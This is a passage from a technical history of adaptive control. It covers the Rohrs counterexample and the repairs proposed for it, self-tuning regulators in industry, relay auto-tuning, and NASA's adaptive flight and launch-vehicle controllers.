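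Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* reproduces the effect in a very simple system. The real plant is y(t+1) = θ₀·y(t) + a + u(t), and the controller's model leaves out the constant a. The output can still settle exactly at its target, y₀, because the controller's estimate of θ₀ becomes θ₀ + a/y₀, which compensates for the missing constant. With Åström's settings and y₀ = 1, this equilibrium is stable at a = 0.9, and the usual linear test puts the limit of stability near a = 0.95. Above that limit, small deviations grow until the output is so large that the missing constant matters less by comparison. The estimate then improves, and the output comes back. The same slides describe a second cause of bursting, in which sensor noise enters the controller's parameters through the adjustment rule. Even a stable linear system can then show rare, very large excursions, and if the parameter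 noise is strong enough, the variance of the output is infinite.

The remedy is an input that varies enough to keep determining the plant's parameters, a property called persistent excitation. An input is persistently exciting of order n if no fixed weighted sum of n successive samples is always zero. A constant input does not meet this condition at order 2, since each sample minus the previous one is zero, so it can determine only one parameter. A sine wave meets it at order 2 and can determine two. For the plant above, the lag of the output behind a sine-wave input gives c, and the ratio of their amplitudes then gives b.

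The plant has to run less steadily so that the controller can learn. A chemical plant, for example, has to wobble around its setpoint. This is Feldbaum's dual-control problem, and later methods have eased it without removing it. In *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026), an adaptive controller for a simulated aircraft learned from data recorded in advance as well as live data, but sinusoidal commands still gave better results than constant ones.

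### The Rohrs counterexample

At the start of the 1980s Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, and his co-workers examined what the newly proved controllers would do on a plant slightly more complicated than the proofs allowed. Their published account is by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The plant was

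2/(s+1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The controller's design took account of the first factor only. The second is a fast, well-damped response that dies away about fifteen times as quickly, the kind of detail that engineers routinely leave out of a model. The reference model was 3/(s+3), and the controller was u = k_r·r + k_y·y, with the rules

k_r′ = −e·r, k_y′ = −e·y

Without the neglected factor, gains of k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would make the loop match the model exactly. The simulations started from k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, at which the real loop is stable. With fixed gains, the real loop is stable for k_y down to about −17.

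The experimenters varied the command r and a disturbance d, which they added to the plant's output before the controller measured it.

| Command r | Disturbance d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within about 70 seconds |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, then unstable within about 10 minutes |
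| 0 | 3.0 | Output seems to settle, then unstable within about 20 minutes |

At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles per second, the real loop lags by 180 degrees, so a correction arrives with its sign reversed and adds to the error. The adjustment rule multiplies the error by a signal of the same frequency and accumulates the product, so its response to the error keeps growing, first in proportion to time and then explosively. At 8 radians per second the lag is 133 degrees, and this first mechanism does not operate. A designer can avoid it by keeping fast sine waves out of the command.

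The last two runs are more troubling, since a designer can't choose the disturbances. The final row is simple enough to work out by hand. With a command of zero, the reference model's output is zero, so the error equals the measured output. Writing K for −k_y, the strength of the feedback, the rule becomes

K′ = e²

A square is never negative, so K can only rise. Feedback shrinks the effect of the disturbance to e = 3/(1 + 2K) but never to zero. Hence

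K′ = 9/(1 + 2K)²

K starts at 0.65 and passes 17 after about 800 seconds, and the neglected dynamics then make the loop unstable. For most of that time the output keeps improving, because the rising gain reduces the error. The rule raises the gain when an error persists, much as the MH-96 raised it when the signal was quiet.

A smaller disturbance only delays instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the time four times as long. In another run, where the neglected dynamics were less well damped, a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t caused instability in about the same time as the larger one had, because the gain did not have to drift as far. Filtering the error did not help, since it lowered the dangerous frequency. They also noted that hum from the mains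 supply is a persistent disturbance of this kind.

### The dispute over it

In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". They had already corrected errors that two colleagues found in their original simulations. By 1985 they had softened this conclusion, saying that engineers could consider the algorithms where something else guaranteed stability, such as a switch to a known stable backup controller.

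The journal printed a reply by Åström directly after the 1985 paper. He accepted the simulations but thought the explanation missed part of the problem. A constant command can determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two, so they were free to drift along a curve until the gain was too high. In *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1983) and *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984), he had approximated the slow movement of the gains and found a line of resting points for a constant command but a single point for a sine wave. If the sine wave is slow enough, and large enough to outweigh the disturbances, the gains stay near that point. Where nobody can guarantee such a command, he suggested following what he described as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". The controller would monitor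 the excitation and, when it was too weak, either add some of its own or stop adapting.

Rohrs and his co-workers replied that the sine wave at 16.1 radians per second that made the first run unstable was itself persistently exciting by the usual definition. The excitation therefore has to be at low frequencies, where the model is good, and strong enough to outweigh any high-frequency signals. Even then, the controller may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. Mareels likewise cites examples in which a persistently exciting input did not stabilize a loop that failed the 90-degree condition.

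The two sides agreed about most of the mechanism but disagreed about what was at fault. Rohrs and colleagues faulted the algorithms, and Åström faulted their use without suitable inputs. The distinction matters little for a plant that spends months at one setpoint, because the unmodified algorithm will drift there and someone has to prevent it. Åström's answer in effect adds a requirement to the specification about the signals the controller must receive before it may learn. Anderson later wrote that the counterexample had "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms", and he counted it among the failures that have both an explanation and a remedy. The simulations support that narrower reading, because they show that a class of algorithms is unsafe as published but do not rule out modified versions.

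The argument ended amicably. Åström thanked Rohrs in print for "sticking your neck out" as a young researcher, and the same year Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) published *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*. The example became a standard test. Altın and Barton later constructed a similar failure for iterative learning control, in which a machine repeats one motion and improves it with each attempt.

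### A model that suits only some controllers

A controller can also be adapted in steps rather than continuously. An engineer runs the plant for a while, fits a model to the data, designs a better controller for that model, installs it and repeats. This method can fail at the moment a new controller is installed, although it looks safer than continuous adjustment because the parameters stay fixed between redesigns.

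Suppose that the fitted model is 1/(s+1) and the real plant is

1/((s+1)(0.1s+1))

If the model and the real system receive the same sudden change of input, their outputs never differ by more than 8 per cent of the final value. With a feedback gain of 1, both settle smoothly within about two seconds. An engineer who saw these results would reasonably accept the model.

In the model, a higher gain is always better. A gain of 100 would bring the output to its final value within a twentieth of a second, without overshooting. At that gain, the real plant overshoots by 58 per cent, oscillates five times a second and takes most of a second to settle. If the plant also had a further lag of a fiftieth of a second, which would hardly show in the earlier data, the loop would be unstable.

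The model was accurate for a controller with a gain of 1 because that controller never drove the plant fast enough for the missing lag to matter. Anderson concludes more generally that a model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that an adaptive algorithm makes based on its model may cause instability.

There is a way to check a new controller in advance. Let P be the stable plant's response at some frequency, M the stable model's, and T the response of the complete feedback loop that the new controller would form with the model. The new controller is sure to be stable on the real plant if, at every frequency,

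|P/M − 1| · |T| < 1

In the example, the left-hand side never exceeds 0.08 with a gain of 1, but it reaches 0.90 with a gain of 100, which leaves very little room for anything else the model omits. But nobody knows P, and data from the current loop give a fair estimate of it only at the frequencies that the current controller excites. The higher-gain controller relies on higher frequencies.

Small changes let the engineer correct the model between redesigns, because each slight increase in the speed of the loop produces data about slightly higher frequencies. This takes longer, since a controller that could have gone from a gain of 1 to a gain of 20 in one redesign needs many.

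Controllers that switch between models have the same problem. In the 1990s, Narendra and Balakrishnan proposed running several models in parallel, choosing the one with the smallest prediction error and then fine-tuning it. Switching lets a controller respond faster than gradual adjustment does when the plant changes suddenly. But the model that predicts best under the present controller may predict poorly under the next one, and a single switch can change the controller by as much as the candidates differ. Safe switching therefore requires comparing past predictions and also testing the candidate controller, for example with the inequality above and a cautious allowance for model error, and rejecting it if it fails, even if its model fits best.

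### The repairs and what they cost

Most of the repairs from the 1980s change the adjustment rule so that the controller's parameters can't drift indefinitely. We can compare these repairs on the last run in Rohrs's table, where K′ = e² and the loop fails at K = 17.

A dead zone stops the adjustment whenever the error is small. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Yakubovich used the idea in learning algorithms in the 1960s, and Peterson and Narendra applied it to the drift problem in 1982. If the controller ignores errors below 0.5, K stops at 2.5, after about four seconds. However, an error of up to 0.5 can remain permanently, even if the disturbance later disappears. The designer also has to know roughly how large the disturbance can be. With a dead zone of 0.05, the loop would fail before K reached 29.5, the value at which the adjustment would stop.

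Leakage adds a term that steadily pulls the parameters back towards zero or towards a prior guess:

K′ = e² − σ·K

With σ = 0.01, K settles at about 5.8. The designer does not need to know the size of the disturbance to write the rule, although a large enough disturbance could still push K too far. The drawback is that when there is no disturbance and little excitation, the leak still pulls parameters away from their correct values, so the controller gradually loses what it has learned and the error no longer goes to zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such modifications with regularisation in machine learning, which keeps a network's weights small so that it does not fit noise.

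Parameter projection confines each parameter to a range that the designer sets beforehand. If K may not exceed 10, it rises to 10 and stays there. Projection has produced some of the strongest guarantees. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that it keeps all the signals bounded for any command, for a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) obtained a related result for plants in which the controller can measure every internal variable. However, a bounded output may still be a poor one. Projection also requires some of the knowledge that adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary, because the designer must supply a range that contains the right parameters. *Revisiting Model Reference Adaptive Control*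 (Shahab and Miller) requires the sign of the plant's high-frequency gain as well.

Normalisation addresses the MIT rule's sensitivity to large signals. Dividing the adjustment by 1 + y_m² turns the stability condition of the earlier example from R² < 2 into

R²/(1 + R²) < 2

which holds for every command. The controller now learns more slowly when the signals are large, which may be exactly when an operator wants it to learn quickly. Normalisation also does nothing about drift on its own. In Rohrs's last run the rule would become K′ = e²/(1 + e²), which is still never negative.

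Slow adaptation helps with both stability and analysis. If the parameters change much more slowly than the plant responds, an engineer can treat them as constant, work out how the plant behaves, and then average the adjustment over time, as in the sine wave calculation above. This separation of time scales greatly simplifies the mathematics. According to Åström, a direct adaptive controller with four parameters on a second-order plant needs ten coupled equations, or twenty if it estimates by least squares, whereas averaging leaves only the equations for the parameters. The stability results for averaging strictly require very slow adaptation, though he reports that the approximation is often good even when adaptation is fast.

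However, a slowly adapting controller cannot follow a plant that changes quickly, such as an X-15 re-entering the atmosphere. Slow adaptation also delays drift without preventing it. At a tenth of the adaptation gain, Rohrs's last run would take more than two hours to fail instead of a quarter of an hour, which would make the fault harder to find in testing.

None of these repairs gave designers a number for how much unmodelled delay or extra gain the loop can stand, as they have for a fixed-gain controller. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes how finding practically meaningful margins of this kind remained an open problem long after the theory's foundations were laid in the early 1980s, and solves it for one class of plants.

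Anderson also argued that an adaptive algorithm should be able to report that its objective is unattainable. A conventional designer can tell from the model that the plant is too slow or the delay too long for the performance the customer wants. In adaptive control, someone sets the objective before anyone knows the plant, so only the algorithm can detect this. The objective of Rohrs's controller was zero error under a constant disturbance. No finite value of K could achieve that, and the controller's rule could only keep raising K.

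## Adaptive control in factories and ships, from 1973

Adaptive controllers had run paper machines, an ore crusher and a supertanker by the time Rohrs and his co-workers published their counterexample. Factories posed a different problem from aircraft. A pilot's commands change constantly, but a newsprint machine keeps the same setpoint for long periods, and its controller mainly has to limit the variation that disturbances cause in the paper.

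Reducing variation saves money even when the average is already right. Suppose a mill may not sell paper with more than 9 per cent moisture, and the moisture has a standard deviation of one percentage point. To stay two standard deviations inside the limit, the mill has to aim for 7 per cent. If a better controller halves the variation, the mill can aim for 8 per cent and use less steam for drying. Dumont (1989) points out in *System identification and adaptive control in papermaking* that the mill could also use the improvement to produce more paper.

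### The self-tuning regulator

In the 1960s Åström worked for IBM on computer control at the Swedish paper company Billerud. Engineers fitted a model to data from experiments on the paper machine, then calculated the controller that would minimise the variance of the paper's weight and moisture. According to Åström's lecture *Adaptive Control*, the project took about 40 person-years. The model could go out of date whenever the pulp, the grade of paper or the equipment changed.

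The self-tuning regulator automates both jobs. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analysed a version that repeats two steps each time it takes a measurement:

1. It updates a simple model by least squares, which means choosing the parameters that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The calculation is recursive, so it corrects the previous estimate in proportion to the latest prediction error and does not start again from all the data.
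2. It computes the action that would minimise the variance of the output if the estimated model were exactly right. Control engineers call this assumption certainty equivalence. The regulator makes no allowance for its own uncertainty and does no deliberate probing of the kind Feldbaum described.

Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, illustrates the method on a plant with one unknown parameter. With numbers filled in, the plant could be

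y(t+1) = 0.9·y(t) + u(t) + e(t+1) − 0.4·e(t)

Here y is the deviation from the setpoint, u is the control action, and the e's are random shocks with a variance of 1. Part of each shock carries over to the next step, but the regulator's model leaves this out:

y(t+1) = θ·y(t) + u(t) + error

The regulator estimates θ and applies u = −θ·y. The carried-over shocks distort the estimate, so it settles at 0.5 instead of the true value of 0.9. But 0.5 is the best possible gain. It leaves y(t) = e(t), with a variance of 1, and no controller can do better because nobody can predict the next shock. A gain of 0.9 would leave a variance of 1.16.

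The two errors cancel because least squares stops changing the estimate only when the present deviation no longer helps to predict the next one. At that point the controller has removed all predictable deviation. The second theorem in *On Self-Tuning Regulators* gives the same result for more complicated plants, if the estimates converge and the model is large enough.

The designer still has to give the regulator some prior knowledge. In the example, the designer fixes the coefficient of u at 1 to avoid the ambiguity that arises when a controller tries to estimate two parameters under an unchanging feedback law. According to Åström's lecture, this guess must have the right sign and be more than half the true value. The designer also chooses the delay, the number of parameters, the sampling rate and how fast the estimator forgets old data. Dumont warns that a wrong delay or too simple a model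 may make the loop unstable. The most common misuse Åström had seen by 1975 was applying a self-tuner to a control design that would have failed even with the parameters known.

### Trials on paper, ore and tankers

Borisson and Wittenmark (1974), in *An Industrial Application of a Self-Tuning Regulator*, used the method to control moisture on a paper machine and reported very good results at start-up and in steady running. Åström (1987), in *Papermaking*, gives two reasons why the method suited such machines. Engineers cannot prepare settings for each grade of paper in advance, because too many factors determine how a grade behaves. The disturbances are also large enough to keep the estimates accurate, which removes the usual cause of bursting.

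The best-documented trial took place at an iron-ore plant in Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. *Control of an Ore Crusher* (Borisson and Syding, 1973) describes how a computer in Lund, in the far south, controlled one of the plant's six crushers over a telephone line. The plant wanted to feed the crusher as fast as possible without overloading it, since an overload stopped the motor and workers then had to clear out the ore. Ore took 42 seconds to travel from the feeder to the crusher, and lumps still too big after crushing went round again, which took another 74 seconds. The ore's hardness and lump size varied unpredictably.

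The plant normally used a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term) with fixed settings. Staff could retune it by hand, but doing so for each change in the ore would have taken too long, so they ran the crusher at about 170 kW, well below overload. The self-tuner adjusted seven parameters, acted every 20 seconds and settled within about 20 minutes. In one run, with the setpoint raised to 200 kW, it held the average at 198 kW with a standard deviation of about 20 kW. Production rose by 15 per cent, according to Åström's lecture.

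It is uncertain how much of that gain came from adaptation. Borisson and Syding thought the power varied less than it would have under the PI controller at the same level, but they cautioned that a proper comparison needed longer runs. Well-chosen fixed parameters might also have allowed a higher setpoint. The higher flow of ore exposed a gap in the specification. The crushing chamber sometimes filled to the top, which switched the crusher off. This had seldom mattered under the PI controller, which fed the crusher less ore. Borisson and Syding recommended a device to cut the flow before the chamber filled.

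At sea, the incentive was the price of fuel, which rose greatly in the 1970s, according to *A Design Methodology for Adaptive Open-Seas Course-Keeping Control of Containerships* (Tugcu, 1984). By 1975 a self-tuner had steered a supertanker for more than a year. *Adaptive Autopilots for Tankers* (Källström, Åström and colleagues, 1979) describes tests of two designs on three tankers, and the lecture reports that fuel use was 3 per cent lower than with a conventional autopilot. A saving that small is hard to measure in changing wind and waves. In these designs the self-tuner only held a straight course, while a separate regulator made the turns and a prepared schedule compensated for the ship's speed.

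These plants could tolerate mistakes that would have destroyed an aircraft. The crusher had an overload cut-out, and a switch in Kiruna could disconnect it from the computer in Lund. Samad and colleagues add that a chemical reactor's output may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, so its owner can afford an engineer on site to watch and modify the controller. A carmaker installs the same algorithm in many thousands of vehicles and has to recall them to change it. Airliners also require lengthy certification, which is partly why they still fly with PID loops with gains from a prepared schedule.

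### Products and abandoned projects

ASEA, the Swedish electrical company that later became part of ABB, released a self-tuning control system called Novatune at the start of the 1980s. By 1984 it was a business of 30 people and 50 million kronor, with a wide range of applications. ASEA then absorbed Novatune into its general control system, and the ordinary sales and commissioning staff took over from the specialists who had made it succeed. Åström said in his lecture that this handover was difficult.

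The American company Foxboro took a less radical approach with EXACT, which adapted the settings of a PID controller. Nachtigal (1986), in *Adaptive Controller Performance Evaluation*, tried both products in pulp and paper mills and found that EXACT dramatically improved two loops, one on a recovery boiler and one controlling acidity on a paper machine. A companion paper, *Adaptive Controller Simulated Process Results* (Nachtigal, 1986), uses simulation because it is difficult, if not impossible, to test two controllers under identical conditions in a mill. The same difficulty weakens the before-and-after figures from Kiruna and the tankers.

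Dumont reported that one vendor tried to turn the early Swedish work on paper machines into a product but gave up without disclosing why. A Canadian company tried self-tuning on a machine that made linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard boxes, but could not make it reliable enough to run continuously. Its controller used several extra measurements, so it had more parameters to estimate than the data could determine. Another Canadian company claimed to have run a self-tuner on a fine-paper machine for several years. Dumont judged that the pioneering work had had little influence on how mills controlled their machines.

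Operators also worried about losing control of the plant. When the chemical company Lubrizol tried self-tuning software from Emerson, it gave operators a way to switch the adaptation off. A Lubrizol engineer said the operators never needed it, though this account comes from Emerson, the vendor.

### Tuning at the push of a button

A large plant may have hundreds of PID controllers, and many are badly tuned because tuning by hand is slow. In *Automatic Tuning of Simple Regulators with Specifications on Phase and Amplitude Margins* (1984), Åström and Hägglund proposed a short experiment that finds the settings automatically.

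When an operator presses a button, a relay temporarily replaces the PID controller. The relay, a two-position switch, raises the input by a fixed amount d when the measurement is below the setpoint and lowers it by d when the measurement is above. Because the plant responds late, the measurement keeps overshooting the setpoint, and the loop settles into a steady oscillation of amplitude a.

The relay's output is a square wave. The part of it at the frequency of the oscillation is a sine wave of amplitude 4d/π, and most plants smooth out the faster parts. The plant has therefore turned a sine wave of amplitude 4d/π into one of amplitude a, with its sign reversed. A proportional controller would keep the same oscillation going if its gain made up exactly for this reduction. That gain is the critical gain:

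K_u ≈ 4d/(πa)

With d = 1 and a = 0.5, K_u is 4/(0.5π), or 2.55. Suppose that each oscillation lasts 10 seconds. The classic tuning rules that Ziegler and Nichols published in 1942 set the PID gain at 0.6 times the critical gain, the integral time at half the period and the derivative time at an eighth of it:

K = 0.6 · 2.55 = 1.53, τ_i = 5 seconds, τ_d = 1.25 seconds

The controller loads these numbers, the relay disconnects, and ordinary PID control resumes. Nothing changes the settings again until someone asks for another test.

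Ziegler and Nichols found the critical gain by raising the gain until the loop oscillated, which risked making it unstable. The relay changes the control signal by at most d, so an operator can keep the plant near its setpoint throughout the test. The MH-96 searched for the critical gain throughout the flight, even when noise or saturation distorted its measurements. The relay test generates its own excitation, runs at a suitable time that an operator chooses, and then stops, so the parameters cannot drift.

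Hang, Astrom and Wang (2002), in *Relay feedback auto-tuning of process controllers*, point out that the relay test has another advantage over self-tuners. Self-tuners require a rough estimate of the plant's speed to set the sampling rate, and the relay test provides one from the period of the oscillation. The method is less accurate on plants with long delays or complicated dynamics. For a plant with a gain of 1 and a delay five times its time constant, the formula gives a critical gain of 1.28, when the true value is 1.13. The test also measures the plant at only one frequency, which is enough for many PID loops but not for controllers that rely on a detailed model.

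Auto-tuning was also easier to adopt. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) notes that a new way of tuning PID controllers may affect only the person who tunes the loop. A new type of controller needs new software, a way to obtain models and often a tool that non-experts can use without making errors.

### Gain scheduling

An auto-tuned controller keeps its settings when the plant changes. If the change depends on something measurable, engineers can prepare for it with gain scheduling, using a table like those in the supersonic autopilots of the 1950s.

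For example, the turning force of a ship's rudder at a given angle grows roughly with the square of the ship's speed. If the right gain is 1 at 8 metres per second, it is about 4 at 4 metres per second. An autopilot with only those two entries in its table would interpolate between them and use a gain of 2.5 at 6 metres per second, where the right value is about 1.8. The table therefore needs more entries where the plant changes quickly.

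The gain changes as soon as the speed does, so the controller doesn't have to learn from errors first. Åström therefore recommends scheduling where adaptation must be very fast. But a schedule based on speed cannot correct for the ship's load. Building the table also takes work, as the Air Force had complained. Auto-tuning makes this much easier in a factory, because an operator can run the relay test at each operating condition and store the results. *Industrial Adaptive Controllers Based on Frequency Response Techniques* (1991) describes products that use automatic tuning both to build their schedules and to start continuous adaptation.

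### What industry kept

PID controllers still dominate the process industries, and all the major vendors supply software that tunes them automatically, according to a second chapter from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019). Åström reports in his lecture that many relay auto-tuners are in use and that experience with them has been excellent, but he asks why self-tuning regulators are not more widely used. The histories of Novatune and the Canadian linerboard machine suggest that the self-tuner needed more expert attention than most plants could give it. *Practical Experiences of Adaptive Techniques* (1990) had already stressed that ordinary plant staff must be able to use such products. Continuous adaptation survived in EXACT MV, a later relative of Foxboro's controller, which adapts both its feedback and its response to as many as four measured disturbances, according to a Schneider Electric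 data sheet.

The latest broad survey is the one from March 2018 in which 18 per cent of respondents credited adaptive control with high impact. Samad and colleagues also divided the answers by background:

| Background | High impact | Low or no impact |
|---|---|---|
| Process industries (34 people) | 9% | 50% |
| Aerospace (14) | 29% | 36% |
| Automotive (10) | 30% | 50% |

Adaptive control's early commercial products came from the process industries, yet engineers in those industries rated it lowest in the survey. The groups were small, however, and only three or four people in each rated it highly. The survey also did not list auto-tuning or gain scheduling separately, so someone whose plant relied on auto-tuned PID loops would probably have credited PID control rather than adaptive control.

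A more recent review, by Skogestad (2023), covers the standard elements that industry uses to build advanced control systems. The first ones it lists, such as cascaded loops, ratio control and selectors, connect simple controllers, none of which needs to learn. Respondents to the 2018 survey nevertheless expected adaptive control to have more impact in future, and 44 per cent thought that impact would be high.

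## The return of adaptive control to aircraft and rockets, 1990s to 2026

By the 1990s, ordinary flight rarely needed an adaptive autopilot. Orr and VanZwieten write in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* that digital computers had given designers accurate simulations and simple gain schedules, which left adaptive control mostly to academics. But a gain schedule covers only the conditions its designers prepared for, so it has no entry for a jammed tail surface or a rocket that bends at a different frequency from the one in the model. NASA began to test adaptive controllers for such cases, adding them to conventional controllers that already worked.

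### A neural network on an F-15

In early 2006 NASA flew a learning controller on a heavily modified F-15 fighter, which Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) describe in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. The controller's conventional part used dynamic inversion, which runs a simplified model of the aircraft backwards to calculate how far each control surface has to move to produce the rotation the pilot wants. A PID loop corrected the remaining errors.

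Three small neural networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, then added their own corrections. Each was only a weighted sum of six to ten signals, such as the error, its accumulated sum and the commands in the other axes. The weights changed by the rule

W′ = −G·(e·B + L·|e|·W)

Here W is a weight, B is the signal it multiplies, e is the correction the PID loop is making, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L is leakage that acts only while there is an error, so during quiet flight the network keeps what it has learned. The designers also limited the size of the weights and gave the errors a dead zone, set at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when a healthy simulated aircraft manoeuvred fairly hard. The leakage, the weight limits and the dead zone were all versions of repairs that theorists had worked out in the 1980s.

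In the first test, the computer froze the left half of the horizontal tail. A pull on the stick then produced half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. Flight measurements showed that the stick caused more roll than pitch. Two test pilots flew in formation behind another aircraft, first with the tail working normally, then with the simulated failure, and then with the failure and the neural networks turned on.

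The networks generally improved the pitch response, but the pilots encountered a tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rocking. In a briefing on the flights, Bosworth noted that the weights had moved in the right direction and pointed to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. The learning rule had no term for the pilot's adaptation. A pilot who had learned to counter an unwanted roll could overcorrect once the network started to remove it, which would give the network a new error to learn from.

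The second test made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how its canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that, without adaptation, the strength of the control loop could have fallen by 46 per cent at the mildest setting before the aircraft became unstable, but by only 7 per cent at the harshest.

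Adaptation brought the aircraft's response closer to the reference model and improved the margins, although the team had not yet tried it at the harshest setting. But the weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, so a margin measured on one manoeuvre might not hold on the next. Nothing in the rule made it build up a reserve of stability, because it stopped learning once the error was small. The damage was also milder than intended, since the real aircraft was more stable than its aerodynamic model predicted.

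### Simpler laws on an F/A-18

Engineers qualify flight software by checking that it responds predictably to a set of test conditions, which is difficult if its gains depend on what happened earlier in the flight. NASA therefore used its next project to find out whether a very simple adaptive law could pass the traditional tests and still make a damaged aircraft safer. Pavlock, Larson and Less report on the flights, which ended in January 2011, in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*.

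Five pilots flew an F/A-18 fighter on ten research flights with three versions of the adaptive control law. The simplest had one adaptive gain in pitch and one in roll. The next used the same two gains but adjusted them differently when the aircraft moved in undesirable ways. The most complex had a second gain in each axis to deal with failures that made a pitch command roll the aircraft or a roll command pitch it.

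All three adaptive controllers tracked a target better than the non-adaptive controller when the engineers reduced the aircraft's damping. With reduced pitch damping, the three performed almost equally well, so the extra complexity didn't help. It did help when roll damping was low or when the failure coupled pitch and roll. The most complex version also earned consistently better handling ratings than the others, but the aircraft still handled worse and gave the pilot a higher workload than it did without a failure.

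The pilots also noticed small, unwanted nose movements, which they called "pitch bobbles", while getting into position for a tracking task. The simulator sessions had often skipped this part of the flight. The test plan was incomplete because it covered only the manoeuvres the engineers wanted to measure and left out the ones that connected them.

### Three lost rockets

A large rocket steers by swivelling its engines. Many rockets are aerodynamically unstable, so steering one is like balancing a broom on a hand. The rocket topples if the controller reacts too weakly, but too strong a reaction can shake the long, flexible body or set the propellant sloshing. The gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts, therefore has to stay between a lower and an upper critical value, and designers usually keep it a factor of two (6 decibels) away from each.

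Those critical values come from a model. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, name three rockets whose models were wrong. The first Pegasus XL was lost in 1994 because poor aerodynamic modelling led to inadequate control. In 1995, the Conestoga bent at a different frequency from the one its designers had assumed. Its controller reacted to the bending and drove the steering into a limit cycle, which used up the hydraulic fluid. In 1998, a modelling error on the first Delta III caused excessive roll commands, which also used up the hydraulic fluid.

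An adaptive controller might have prevented these losses, but so might a better model. Nobody had vibration-tested the complete Conestoga on the ground. The NASA engineers also cite a review of launch records from 1990 to 2002, which concluded that advanced guidance, navigation and control, a much wider category than adaptive control, might have mitigated 41 per cent of failures that began in other systems.

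NASA first considered supplementing conventional control with adaptive control on Ares I, a tall and flexible rocket for carrying astronauts. Its analysts found that conventional control would be good enough, so the reason to add adaptive control was to handle errors that the analysis might have missed. In November 2012, NASA made the resulting design, Adaptive Augmenting Control, part of the standard software for its next large rocket, the Space Launch System.

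### One multiplier

The conventional controller calculates a steering command, and the adaptive part multiplies the command by a number k, separately in roll, pitch and yaw. When k is 1, the rocket flies exactly as it would without adaptation. Orr and VanZwieten's original law divides k into a fixed floor, k₀, and an adjustable part, k_a:

k = k₀ + k_a

k_a′ = (1 − k_a/k_max)·a·e² − α·k_a·y − β·(k − 1)

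The first term raises the multiplier, k, when the rocket's motion departs from what a reference model predicts. The error, e, combines the errors in angle and rotation rate. The second term lowers k when the steering command contains rapid oscillation. The computer measures this oscillation, y, by filtering out the slow part of the command, then squaring and smoothing the rest. The third term draws k back towards 1.

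The floor was 0.5 and k_max was 1.5, so the multiplier k could range from 0.5 to 2. In the published simulations, a was 500, α was 50,000 and β was 0.05. With these values and angles in radians, k takes about 20 seconds to return 63 per cent of the way to 1 after a disturbance ends. A steady pointing error of about 1 degree would eventually raise k to 1.4, 2.3 degrees would raise it to 1.7, and 11 degrees to 1.98. A rapid oscillation of a quarter of a degree in the engine command would lower it to about 0.55.

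The simulations used the same settings for every fault. In one, the engineers tripled the aerodynamic force that tends to topple the rocket and added a severe change of wind. The conventional controller lost control of the rocket. With adaptation, the multiplier rose to about 1.5 and the rocket stayed under control. In another simulation, the main bending frequency was 30 per cent lower than in the model and the sensor picked up the bending twice as strongly. The adaptation came on ten seconds after lift-off, and the multiplier immediately fell almost to 0.5, then returned towards 1 later in the flight.

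The law that eventually flew has the same three influences in a simpler form. Leaving aside its limits and simplifying one filter, it is

k′/c = K_e·y_e − K_s·y_s − (k − 1)

where y_e measures the tracking error, y_s measures the rapid oscillation, and c sets the speed of adaptation. If both measurements hold steady, k settles at 1 + K_e·y_e − K_s·y_s. The multiplier no longer appears in the first two terms, so it responds more evenly across its range.

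### Where the limits bind

Pei and Rothhaar's *Demonstration of the Space Launch System Augmenting Adaptive Control Algorithm* describes how engineers at NASA's Langley centre tested the controller on a motorised cart that balances a pole. The engineers first switched off the adaptation and found the critical values of the loop's gain by trial. The cart could barely hold the pole up at 0.52 times the design gain, and it shook seven times a second at 4.2 times the design gain.

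They then switched the adaptation on and cut the gain to 0.4. The multiplier rose to an average of 1.7, which made the effective gain 0.4 · 1.7 = 0.68, and the pole stayed up. At 0.27, the multiplier went to its limit of 2 and stayed there. The effective gain was

0.27 · 2 = 0.54

which is just above the critical 0.52. A cut to 0.25 would have left an effective gain of 0.50, and the pole would have fallen. Adaptation had therefore increased the loss of gain that the cart could survive from 48 per cent to 74 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a rocket with exactly 6 decibels of margin can lose half of its steering effectiveness without adaptation, and three-quarters with the multiplier at 2.

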